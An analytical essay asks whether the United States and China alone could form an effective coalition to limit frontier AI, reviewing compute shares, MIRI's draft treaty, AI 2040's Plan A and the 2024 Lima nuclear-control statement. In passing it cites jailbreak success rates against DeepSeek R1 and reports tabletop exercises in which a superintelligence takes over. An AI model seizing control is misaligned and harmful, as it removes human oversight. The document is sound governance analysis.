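# Could the United States and China Alone Form the Smallest Effective AI Coalition?

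## What makes a coalition minimal and effective, and who holds the means to build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power of these chips, known as compute, is scarce, expensive and fairly easy to count, so most proposals for limiting frontier AI by international agreement focus on it. Most of the proposals also start with the United States and China, which have most of the compute and nearly all the leading developers. People who have drafted detailed agreements disagree about whether those two governments could make one work by themselves.

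One answer is that the two leading powers are enough, at least to found and run an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members.

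*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international inspectorate had not found compliant with safety rules. Belfield counts five states that must actively participate: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The last four are chokepoint states, meaning their firms supply something that advanced chips need and few others can make. China is not among the five, and Belfield thinks an inspectorate of US allies without China is the more likely outcome.

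These two lists have only one country in common, largely because their goals differ. Belfield wants to keep frontier training out of unsupervised states. Cutting off their chip supply may be enough for that, since chips go out of date within a few years and a state that cannot buy new ones falls behind. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from exceeding a fixed limit on training compute, which is still possible with old chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate they cite, four times their limit, and an export ban does not affect the chips China already has.

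### Necessary, sufficient, minimal

A coalition is *sufficient*, or effective, for a goal if its members can achieve that goal whatever outsiders would prefer to do. A state is *necessary* if no coalition without it can achieve the goal. A coalition is *minimal* if it is sufficient but would stop being so if any one member left.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, and the goal is to prevent a dangerous training run that needs 20 units. If A and B agree to abstain, the goal is met, because C doesn't have enough compute to do the run alone. If either A or B leaves the agreement, it can do the run by itself. So A and B are both necessary, and together they form a sufficient and minimal coalition. A treaty among all three would also work, but it would not be minimal, since the goal would still be met if C left.

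Now suppose the dangerous run needs only 8 units. A and B are unchanged and both still necessary, but C can now do the run alone. The pair is therefore no longer sufficient, and the minimal coalition is all three.

Even if no deal can work without the United States and China, a deal between them may not be enough. Whether they are necessary depends on what they could do if they stayed out, while whether they are sufficient depends on what everyone else could do. A very large combined share of the world's compute is good evidence that they are necessary but weak evidence that they are sufficient, because the remaining compute could still be enough to be dangerous.

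The remainder can also become dangerous without growing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, the 20-unit run would need fewer than 7 units a year later. C could then do it with its existing 10 units, so the coalition would need C as a member.

A state with little compute can still break a pact if it makes the chips. Suppose, in the example of the 20-unit run, that C owns the only chip factory, which makes 20 units a year. C could keep one year's output or sell it to a fourth state, D. Either way, the pact between A and B fails unless they can make C comply. This is an argument for treating chokepoint states as members.

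It has a limit, though. Suppose the goal is only to keep new chips away from D, and every chip requires both A's designs and C's factory. Then either A or C can stop the trade alone, so each is a minimal coalition of one and neither is necessary. Likewise, being able to block chip sales doesn't mean that Taiwan must sign the agreement.

Moisés Naím made a similar point about diplomacy when he argued for "minilateralism," which means gathering the smallest number of countries that can have the largest impact on a problem. He expected that number to vary greatly from one problem to the next. A pledge by the United States and China about their own nuclear weapons needs only those two states, but a halt to AI training has to include every state that could carry out the forbidden run, unless the members can stop the states left out.

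Scher and colleagues accept this. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", and that without global enforcement the next closest developer would undermine a US–China deal, probably within a couple of years. This is compatible with a council of two because the core of an agreement, the states that negotiate and govern it, can be smaller than its membership, which includes everyone who must comply. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to form the core, with nearly every country as a member. They would keep the core small because rules can change faster when fewer parties must consent.

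Their claim that two countries are enough rests on a prediction that the pair could attract other states with security and access to AI infrastructure, press reluctant ones with sanctions, and suppress any remaining projects. They give plausible grounds for this prediction but don't test it. They also expect that the council might one day admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes Taiwan and the Netherlands well.

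### Schelling's k

Game theory has a standard definition of the smallest workable coalition. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) considers a group in which each member either restrains itself or does as it likes. Each member is better off doing as it likes, whatever the others choose, but is also better off the more the others restrain themselves. Schelling's k is the smallest number of members who can restrain themselves, while all the rest do as they like, and still end up better off than if nobody had shown restraint.

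Let R(m) be the payoff to each restrained player when m players restrain themselves, and L(m) the payoff to each of the others. Then k is the smallest m for which R(m) is greater than L(0). Suppose there are ten states, and restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 3 but adds 1 to the payoff of all ten. Then R(m) = m − 3 and L(m) = m. Three restrained states would only break even, but four would gain 1 each, so k is 4. The six outsiders would gain 4 each without restraining themselves. The members will resent this, but they still do better than with no coalition.

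Whether k members are enough can depend on how many others stay outside the coalition. If shipowners want a lighthouse, k of them can split the cost and break even however many free riders use the light. In whaling, though, if enough vessels hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will gain from their restraint, so the number outside the scheme is what matters. Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels operate. With 100 owners, 90 can agree to sail a third of the time, which puts 30 vessels on the water and leaves room for the 10 who refuse. With 120 owners and the same schedule, all of them have to take part.

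A crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing can work without any other country's participation. A ban on superintelligence is closer to a limit on whaling, which countries outside the agreement can undermine. The ban is probably even more vulnerable, since one determined outsider might be enough to defeat it.

The model also fits AI poorly because Schelling's players are identical. He states that k depends only on how many players join, not on which ones. He partly corrects for this by counting a player as two if it affects others twice as strongly and they affect it twice as strongly. But a state's influence on others and its exposure to them don't necessarily rise together. The United States has several times China's compute, but it would not suffer several times as much from a catastrophe, and a country with no AI chips could lose everything. States' contributions also can't simply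 be added together, because no number of American data centres can replace a Dutch machine that chip factories need. For AI, it therefore matters which states join, and k does not capture that.

A second mismatch is that a coalition can pass Schelling's test, which is whether its members gain, without achieving its goal. The United States and China might both benefit from slowing their race with each other while a third country builds the system they both fear. Conversely, a coalition might have the power to enforce a halt but include a member that would rather race. A lasting agreement has to benefit its members and be able to achieve its goal.

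Scher and colleagues' prediction is closer to the "minimum critical coalition" in Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* (2004), which is the smallest group whose change of course would lead everyone else to follow because following would then be in their interest. If the United States and China are such a group for AI, their coalition would become global largely by itself. Schelling's paper gives a reason to doubt this, because a coalition much larger than k can be too large. It already supplies most of the benefit, so outsiders have no incentive to restrain themselves. The United States and China, with four-fifths of the world's compute, could be such a coalition.

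### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who makes them

The most familiar figures on national shares of AI computing power date from 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May of that year about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters was located in the United States, and 15% in China. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the European Union's share at 5% in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They also wrote that the United States "controls" its 75%, although Epoch AI had measured where the clusters were located, not who controlled them.

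Newer estimates are slightly lower for both the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an October 2026 estimate based on customs records puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world has roughly 18%, more than China. The 2025 figure came from a database of clusters and the 2026 figure from trade and production data, so the apparent one-third drop in China's share may not be real. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound because much of China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

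Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, with a wide margin of error. Including them would raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

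The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used compute equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) and Anthropic 1.2 million. Both companies rent nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that the big American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad, and that Chinese firms can rent compute outside China. Some of the 18% that is in third countries therefore belongs to American firms, and Washington could reach it through its owners without a treaty. The host government could reach the same data centres through its police and their power supply. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw this distinction between ownership and location for the whole supply chain, and warn that neither a firm's headquarters nor its production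 site establishes government control. For example, companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in their map of the chain, while Switzerland itself hosts one.

The developers are more concentrated than the chips. Dror Poleg finds, using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. This is a stronger argument that a coalition needs China than its share of the hardware. China has a tenth of the world's compute, less than the rest of the world combined, but it has the only large group of frontier developers beyond the reach of American law.

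The United States and China do not control all the manufacturing needed for frontier AI. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading chip inside them (Stanford HAI, 2026). China's own production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. At a June 2026 meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, US official Landau argued that no single country controls every part of them (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

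### The jobs an agreement must do

Different countries hold the chips, the companies and the factories, so whether two countries are enough has to be answered separately for each job an agreement must do.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking and enforcement. Its starting principle for agreements that work through hardware is that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. Inspectors must therefore make sure that declared chips do nothing forbidden, that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and that no large stock of existing chips stays hidden. The last task is the hardest, and it gets harder as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner.

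Their scheme covers technical feasibility and leaves the politics aside. With the politics put back, an agreement has five jobs:

- Making commitments. Two governments can always promise things to each other, and the difficulty lies in agreeing on something worth promising and sticking to it.
- Checking them. Each side needs evidence about chips on the other's territory, and possibly about chips that the other's companies own or rent elsewhere.
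- Controlling the supply of new chips, most of which come from factories in neither country.
- Keeping ahead of other developers, so that the limit still means something after a few years.
- Bringing in other states, by persuasion, payment or pressure.

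## Proposals that put the United States and China at the centre

In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, should start working out limits on the technology together. They urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the subject face to face the following month. They thought the world would eventually need a global framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most later proposals also start with the two governments and have many others join. They differ in how much the two would have to give up and how long they could carry on without anyone else.

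### Talks and shared testing

The least demanding proposals would require little more than talks. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, appealed to President Trump's wish to be a peacemaker and urged him to strike an "AI deal" with China. Knight and Singer (2026) gave more detail in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, another *Foreign Affairs* essay, but their proposal is well short of a treaty. The two governments would hold narrow talks on extreme risks, insulated from changes in the wider relationship, and develop common practices for testing models and building safeguards. Neither would slow its own AI development.

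Their rule is that the two sides should discuss how they look for dangers but not what they find. American and Chinese officials could discuss how to design experiments for red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weak points, or when to use other AI models as the attackers, without revealing which attacks succeed. For laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds faster than the published literature does, the governments would exchange security protocols and harmless substitutes for the dangerous experiments, but not the tricks experts use to get a model to help. On safeguards, they would discuss filters and usage limits that sit outside a model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

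Two countries are enough for this, because an exchange of methods sets no limit that outsiders could break. If India and France ignored the talks, American and Chinese testers would still learn from each other. It is less clear how much danger the talks would remove. Knight and Singer worry about a lone individual, living anywhere, who uses a model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. Better safeguards on American and Chinese models would help even if that person lived in a third country, because nearly all the leading models come from those two. But Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safety controls) drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model from 2025, 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from Chinese developers,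 and no talks can improve an open model that people have already downloaded.

Their main precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. China's rules now resemble European and American ones, at least on paper. The pressure came from scientists and international bodies as well as a group of US senators, so the case is poor evidence that talks between the two countries alone would work, though it does suggest that China will rewrite its safety rules without a treaty.

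Singer (2026), writing alone for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, states that the two countries cannot make AI safe by themselves. Some of the most useful measures against AI-assisted bioterrorism are physical, such as better security at biological laboratories, and every country with laboratories would have to adopt them. He wants the United States and China to lay the foundation for that wider effort. His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain, whose AI Security Institute has the technical expertise, could keep US-Chinese talks going when relations worsen. Britain would support the talks without being a party to them, and they could continue without its help.

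### A council of two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ask for far more. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Besides limiting the size of training runs, their draft agreement would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or that might help developers escape inspection. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A well-funded university department could break that rule, so limits this low have to apply to people almost everywhere.

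The draft has three layers, with the Executive Council of the United States and China at the top. Below it, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Member states would then do much of the work at home, where their police and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips. At this bottom layer, the draft gives special support to the two leading powers' own efforts to verify compliance, so neither would have to rely on the technical body's account of what the other was doing.

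Nearly any country could join the agreement, but the council would expand only "as appropriate and necessary", and a state would earn a seat through power or leverage, not good conduct. Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic, since a rule that the United States or China rejected would not hold anyway. They think the halt might last for decades, and a smaller state could obey every restriction for all that time without having a say in them.

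The case for a small council is that improving algorithms would force it to keep lowering the limit on training runs, and fewer members could agree on each change more easily. If each member had a 90% chance of accepting a change, independently of the others, and everyone had to agree, a council of two would pass it 81% of the time and a council of ten 35% of the time.

In a council of two, nobody can break a tie, and the effect of a deadlock depends on the rule already in force. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether to approve a mid-sized training run, the run would not go ahead, and the deadlock would do no harm. If they disagreed about lowering the limit, the old limit would stay in place while algorithms kept improving. Deadlock could therefore stop the council from keeping up with technical progress, which a small council is supposed to make easier.

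To address whether two rivals would run such a body together, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven alliances between enemies who faced a common threat, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the campaign against the Islamic State. These cases show that deep mistrust need not prevent cooperation, but they offer little support for cooperation between two parties alone. Most of the alliances had many members, including more than 40 countries among the Allies of the Second World War and more than 80 partners against the Islamic State. The only one with just two members was the Second United Front, in which the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, then resumed it in 1946.

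The analogy also depends on a threat that both sides recognise. The Soviet Union joined Britain's side after being invaded by Germany. MIRI accepts that superintelligence is a less clear and less external enemy, but expects the danger to become plainer in time. In the situation it finds plausible, one power is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. That may be enough to start a coalition, but it may not sustain one through decades of difficult restraint, since by MIRI's own account coalitions last only as long as the threat that formed them.

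### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a slowdown in place of a long halt. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had become famous the year before for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. The new scenario presents what the group thinks should happen, under the name Plan A. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 when it would otherwise have come in 2030. The deal works roughly as follows:

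1. Both governments publicly declare their AI chips, including where they are and how many new ones are coming, and let the other side inspect the sites. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, so inspectors can ignore laptops and small servers.
2. All new training stops for about six months. Existing data centres go on serving customers, but engineers modify them so that they cannot carry out large training runs.
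3. Training resumes in new data centres whose activity logs anyone can read. Developers publish their methods, though not the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let others run it. Customers' use of AI stays private.
4. Each government regulates its own companies. It can see what companies in the other country are doing, and complain or threaten if it doesn't like it.
5. The new data centres are vulnerable by design, so that each side can destroy the compute that the other has added since the deal began.
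6. When AI systems match the best human experts, in the 2030s, the participants stop again until they know how to control anything more capable.

Kokotajlo discusses the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from the same month. Open research is meant to expose dangerous practices quickly and help safety researchers. It should also let companies in other countries catch up, which he sees as a benefit because it would prevent a few firms or leaders from monopolising AI.

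Scher and colleagues want to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, while Plan A calls for spreading much of it. Any country that reached the frontier with the help of published methods could break the limit, so the deal would need its compliance too. The United States and China would therefore be increasing the number of countries needed for an effective coalition.

80,000 Hours reports that the group puts the chance of governments adopting Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of adoption, and he explained why on a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security.

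He thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably early on. The collapse of the deal comes second on his list, and he mentions a war over Taiwan as one possible cause. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt of the kind MIRI favours could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Partly for this reason, it would allow some progress to continue and plan in advance what would happen to the chips.

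The group has also tested the idea in about ten tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems that have already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the roughly 90 exercises that began without a deal. This is weak evidence, because the proponents ran the games and assumed that the hardest step, reaching an agreement, had already been completed. In one exercise that failed, the governments cut the compute available for AI development without requiring open research. Safety research made little progress, and after a few years a new US administration ended the deal by abandoning the restrictions and raced to build a superintelligence, which took over. Kokotajlo recalls something similar happening about twice.

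### Data centres as hostages

The vulnerable data centres are meant to limit the damage if the deal collapses. Compute would keep growing while the deal lasted. If the leading developers were one year away from superintelligence in 2029, several years' worth of extra chips might let them do the same work in a month by 2033. If the deal broke down then, the resulting race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the compute both sides had added since the deal began if it collapses, which would leave them with roughly what they had at the start.

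Missile strikes on data centres outside Washington or Beijing could lead to a world war. The scenario avoids this by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces can reach them. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and Chinese staff destroy the chips before the Americans can take them. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. Kokotajlo's group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

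The scenario requires the consent of Canada and Mongolia, or of two other countries in their place. Besides providing land, Canada would help to take over the data centres on its soil. When his interviewer suggested that Canadians might protest, Kokotajlo replied that the two powers could choose a different country. He thinks many would volunteer. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could ask for money, part-ownership of the data centres and information about what happens inside them in return for its land.

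Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations when they are sovereign actors. Kokotajlo's answer partly meets this objection, because if many countries would accept the role, no particular one is necessary in the sense defined earlier. But the two superpowers still need a host, and they have fewer choices than he implies, because a suitable host must be exposed to one superpower and willing to hold the other's most valuable property. A new government in the host country could also cut off the electricity or demand better terms, and the balance between the superpowers would then depend on a country that neither had wanted to include.

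Friedman's second objection, which applies wherever the data centres are built, is that each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis. A nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still retaliate because some of its weapons will survive, but neither side could count on the data centres in Canada and Mongolia surviving one. Both sides could lose their chips because of a false alarm.

Plan A has an alternative that requires no host. Engineers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Either side could then shut down the other's new compute remotely and without bloodshed. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, because someone might hack the codes or build in a way round them, but he thinks either might be enough. If the codes proved reliable, this part of the deal could involve only the two governments and the largely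 Taiwanese factories that would have to make the chips.

### Disagreement between equals

Destroying a rival's data centres is a last resort, and most disputes would be about smaller things. In the scenario's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while it is in use. This alarms American regulators, who rely on examining a system before release, because the system could later acquire abilities that nobody had examined. Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other on the telephone until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too. More generally, the participants ban a practice when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

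*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a reader who likes the plan's openness, argues that Plan A leaves out half of the deal because it has detailed arrangements for monitoring and destruction but almost none for making decisions. States usually sign agreements to limit what they can fight about. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedures, for example, are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Under Plan A that contest would continue, and each side would gain a new way to cripple the other's economy. The critic doubts the gap would be easy to fill, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If other countries had votes, neither power would want them to hold the deciding one.

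Having only two members is part of the problem. If votes are weighted by power, the stronger side wins every decision, and if they are equal, any disagreement ends in a tie. The remaining options are unanimity, which lets either side block any decision, and judgement by an outsider, who effectively becomes a third member of the core.

One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, the author added, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be much better than the present situation. Kokotajlo takes the same position in his interview. He expects "a lot of yelling" at first, with governments settling disputes case by case, and hopes a more formal process run by technical experts will develop later.

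This is a fair answer to anyone comparing Plan A with an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing for a president deciding whether to sign. The critic argues that the president would be exchanging a diffuse and uncertain danger for a definite one, because a rival could disable much of the country's economy at will. The rival might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety, perhaps because its own economy relied less on AI chips and would suffer less. There is also no equivalent of the radar that detects a missile launch, since experts would have to judge whether a training method is dangerous, and they often disagree.

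The Cold War suggests that two rivals can handle disputes without an arbiter if they have enough time. The United States and the Soviet Union took complaints about their 1972 arms treaties to a joint commission that could make decisions only when both agreed. In 1983, American intelligence spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated one of the treaties, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty survived the six-year argument because one radar did little to change the balance of power. Continual learning would spread long before a six-year argument about it ended.

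In the scenario, the participants limit how fast each country can add robots and compute. *plan a by ai 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects these limits to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious figure for the two countries to settle on. Limits proportional to population would reduce China's lead in robots. Washington would object to limits based on the number of robots each country already has, because they would preserve that lead. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

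Two governments could also cooperate at the expense of other states. In one of the Plan A exercises, researchers succeeded in making AI systems obedient, the US president used them to become a dictator, and he and Xi divided the world between them. Kokotajlo recalls that the player representing Europe tried to prevent this and probably failed. One exercise is weak evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it illustrates a drawback of keeping the core at two. The other states would have no vote on what the two did with the technology once they controlled it.

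### Which proposals stop at two

The proposal closest to a lasting two-member institution is a joint laboratory called OpenSeek, described in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute. Both governments would channel their AI investments into the lab so that it could quickly build up the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt a version for each country. The lab could end the race between its two owners without anyone else's permission, but it would place no limit on other countries and would stay ahead of them only as long as it outspent them. It would let the United States and China share the lead, but would offer little to anyone who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it.

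Kokotajlo, by contrast, now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. One rule he suggests would require American developers to spend 80% of their compute on customers and only 20% on research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter or a half. He thinks China would gain only a little ground, because Chinese developers borrow so many ideas from American ones that they would slow down too. He also thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already accepted some of the burden.

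Kokotajlo does not expect the deal to remain bilateral, whoever goes first. It "can't really stay that way", he told 80,000 Hours, because other countries will build advanced AI and large parts of the chip supply chain are outside both countries. In the scenario, the two governments consult others from the beginning, and within a year or two most major countries belong to what becomes the Consortium. Its members have unequal influence, and Kokotajlo admits that the scenario skips over the negotiations. He considers it necessary that every country with a significant AI programme or a significant part of the supply chain takes part.

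Two members are enough only for the proposals that leave other countries free to act as they like, namely the talks, the exchange of testing methods and the joint laboratory. Both detailed plans for limiting frontier AI need more members. Kokotajlo would bring other states into the negotiations almost immediately. Scher and colleagues come closest to a two-country coalition because they think two countries can govern the agreement, but nearly every country would be a member of it.

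## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest limit on AI that the American and Chinese governments have both put in writing. China had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). No third government took part, so the statement is some evidence of what the two governments can settle by themselves.

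### From Woodside to Lima

The Biden administration had wanted this agreement a year earlier. Before the two presidents met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, news reports suggested that the United States was seeking a deal to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Failing that, it hoped to start formal talks on the subject. It got neither, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was left to continue the discussion with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The presidents did agree to hold government talks on AI safety in general.

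Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. US officials said beforehand that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and expected no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to promise human control of nuclear weapons. American officials hoped the Geneva talks might soon lead to such a promise from China, according to Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a Sandia National Laboratories paper.

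The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended the talks and said the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls. The official accounts are consistent with this. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the American side raised the "misuse of AI, including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government republished, says China objected to American "restrictions and repression" and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

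*China, US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear agreement later that year, but this may overstate the meeting's role. Neither government listed a defence ministry among the participants, who came mainly from foreign affairs, technology and economic agencies. Sullivan also discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in late August, and he had his own channel to Wang.

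In September, China declined to endorse a text from a Seoul summit on military AI. A reporter in Lima described that text as ruling out AI in nuclear launches and asked Sullivan what had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing, but that the two countries now had an agreement they did not have at Woodside.

### One sentence in several versions

The two presidents signed no joint text, and each government published its own account. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), at 08:28 on 17 November, and a second account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), at 12:04 that day.

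| Subject | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 08:28 | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | "address the risks of AI systems" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems" |
| AI safety | "improve AI safety" | Absent | "make AI safer" |
| Human control of the nuclear decision | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| Military AI | "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "prudent and responsible attitude" |

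After the verb, the sentence on nuclear weapons is identical in all three English texts. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" has no obvious practical meaning. The omissions matter more, because anyone reading only the main Chinese account would not know that Xi had endorsed anything about AI risk or military AI. The second account follows the American wording so closely that the two sides probably agreed on the language in advance, and Beijing chose to give some of it less prominence.

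The Chinese text in Nanhai Today's *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024) is slightly softer on the nuclear point than the English translation. It uses *ying* (应), "should", where the English has "stressed the need".

None of these versions uses the word "AI" in the clause about nuclear weapons, but the surrounding passage is about AI. Only the state news agency made the connection explicit. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) describes the leaders as calling for human control "instead of AI".

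Some later summaries overstate the promise. The Los Angeles Times described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and Camp and Bachman describe an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The presidents endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is only a small part of nuclear command and control.

### How much a machine may still do

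The Lima statement allows software to supply all the information behind a nuclear decision, as long as a human makes the decision. For example, a satellite might detect several heat sources over an enemy's missile fields. One AI system might classify them as a missile attack and estimate the targets, and another might rank the possible responses. A president with ten minutes to choose might then pick the first on the list.

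The quality of the warning would then matter a great deal. Suppose the first system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A president told that the system was 99% accurate might think an alarm was almost certainly real, and the Lima statement doesn't require anyone to correct that mistake.

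The United States had already gone further without China in 2022, when it joined Britain and France in promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning and advice to commanders, and "executing" what happens after the order. The Lima statement uses neither word. Even the 2022 wording permits AI at all these stages as long as people remain involved, and it doesn't define how much involvement is enough.

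Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that AI can make a crisis more dangerous even if neither country fully delegates the use of nuclear weapons to a machine. China seems to share at least some of this worry. A 2021 Chinese position paper she cites warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Governments find it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch a weapon on its own. The harder problems come from how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines, which the Lima statement does not cover.

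### Why they started there, and what would count as a breach

In *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) explained the choice of subject to reporters. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward principle to build on. He saw a longer-term risk that two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, but he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

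The statement commits the two countries to very little. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither agreed to change any system or report on one. The statement is not legally binding and sets no penalty, so a country that abandoned it would mainly face embarrassment.

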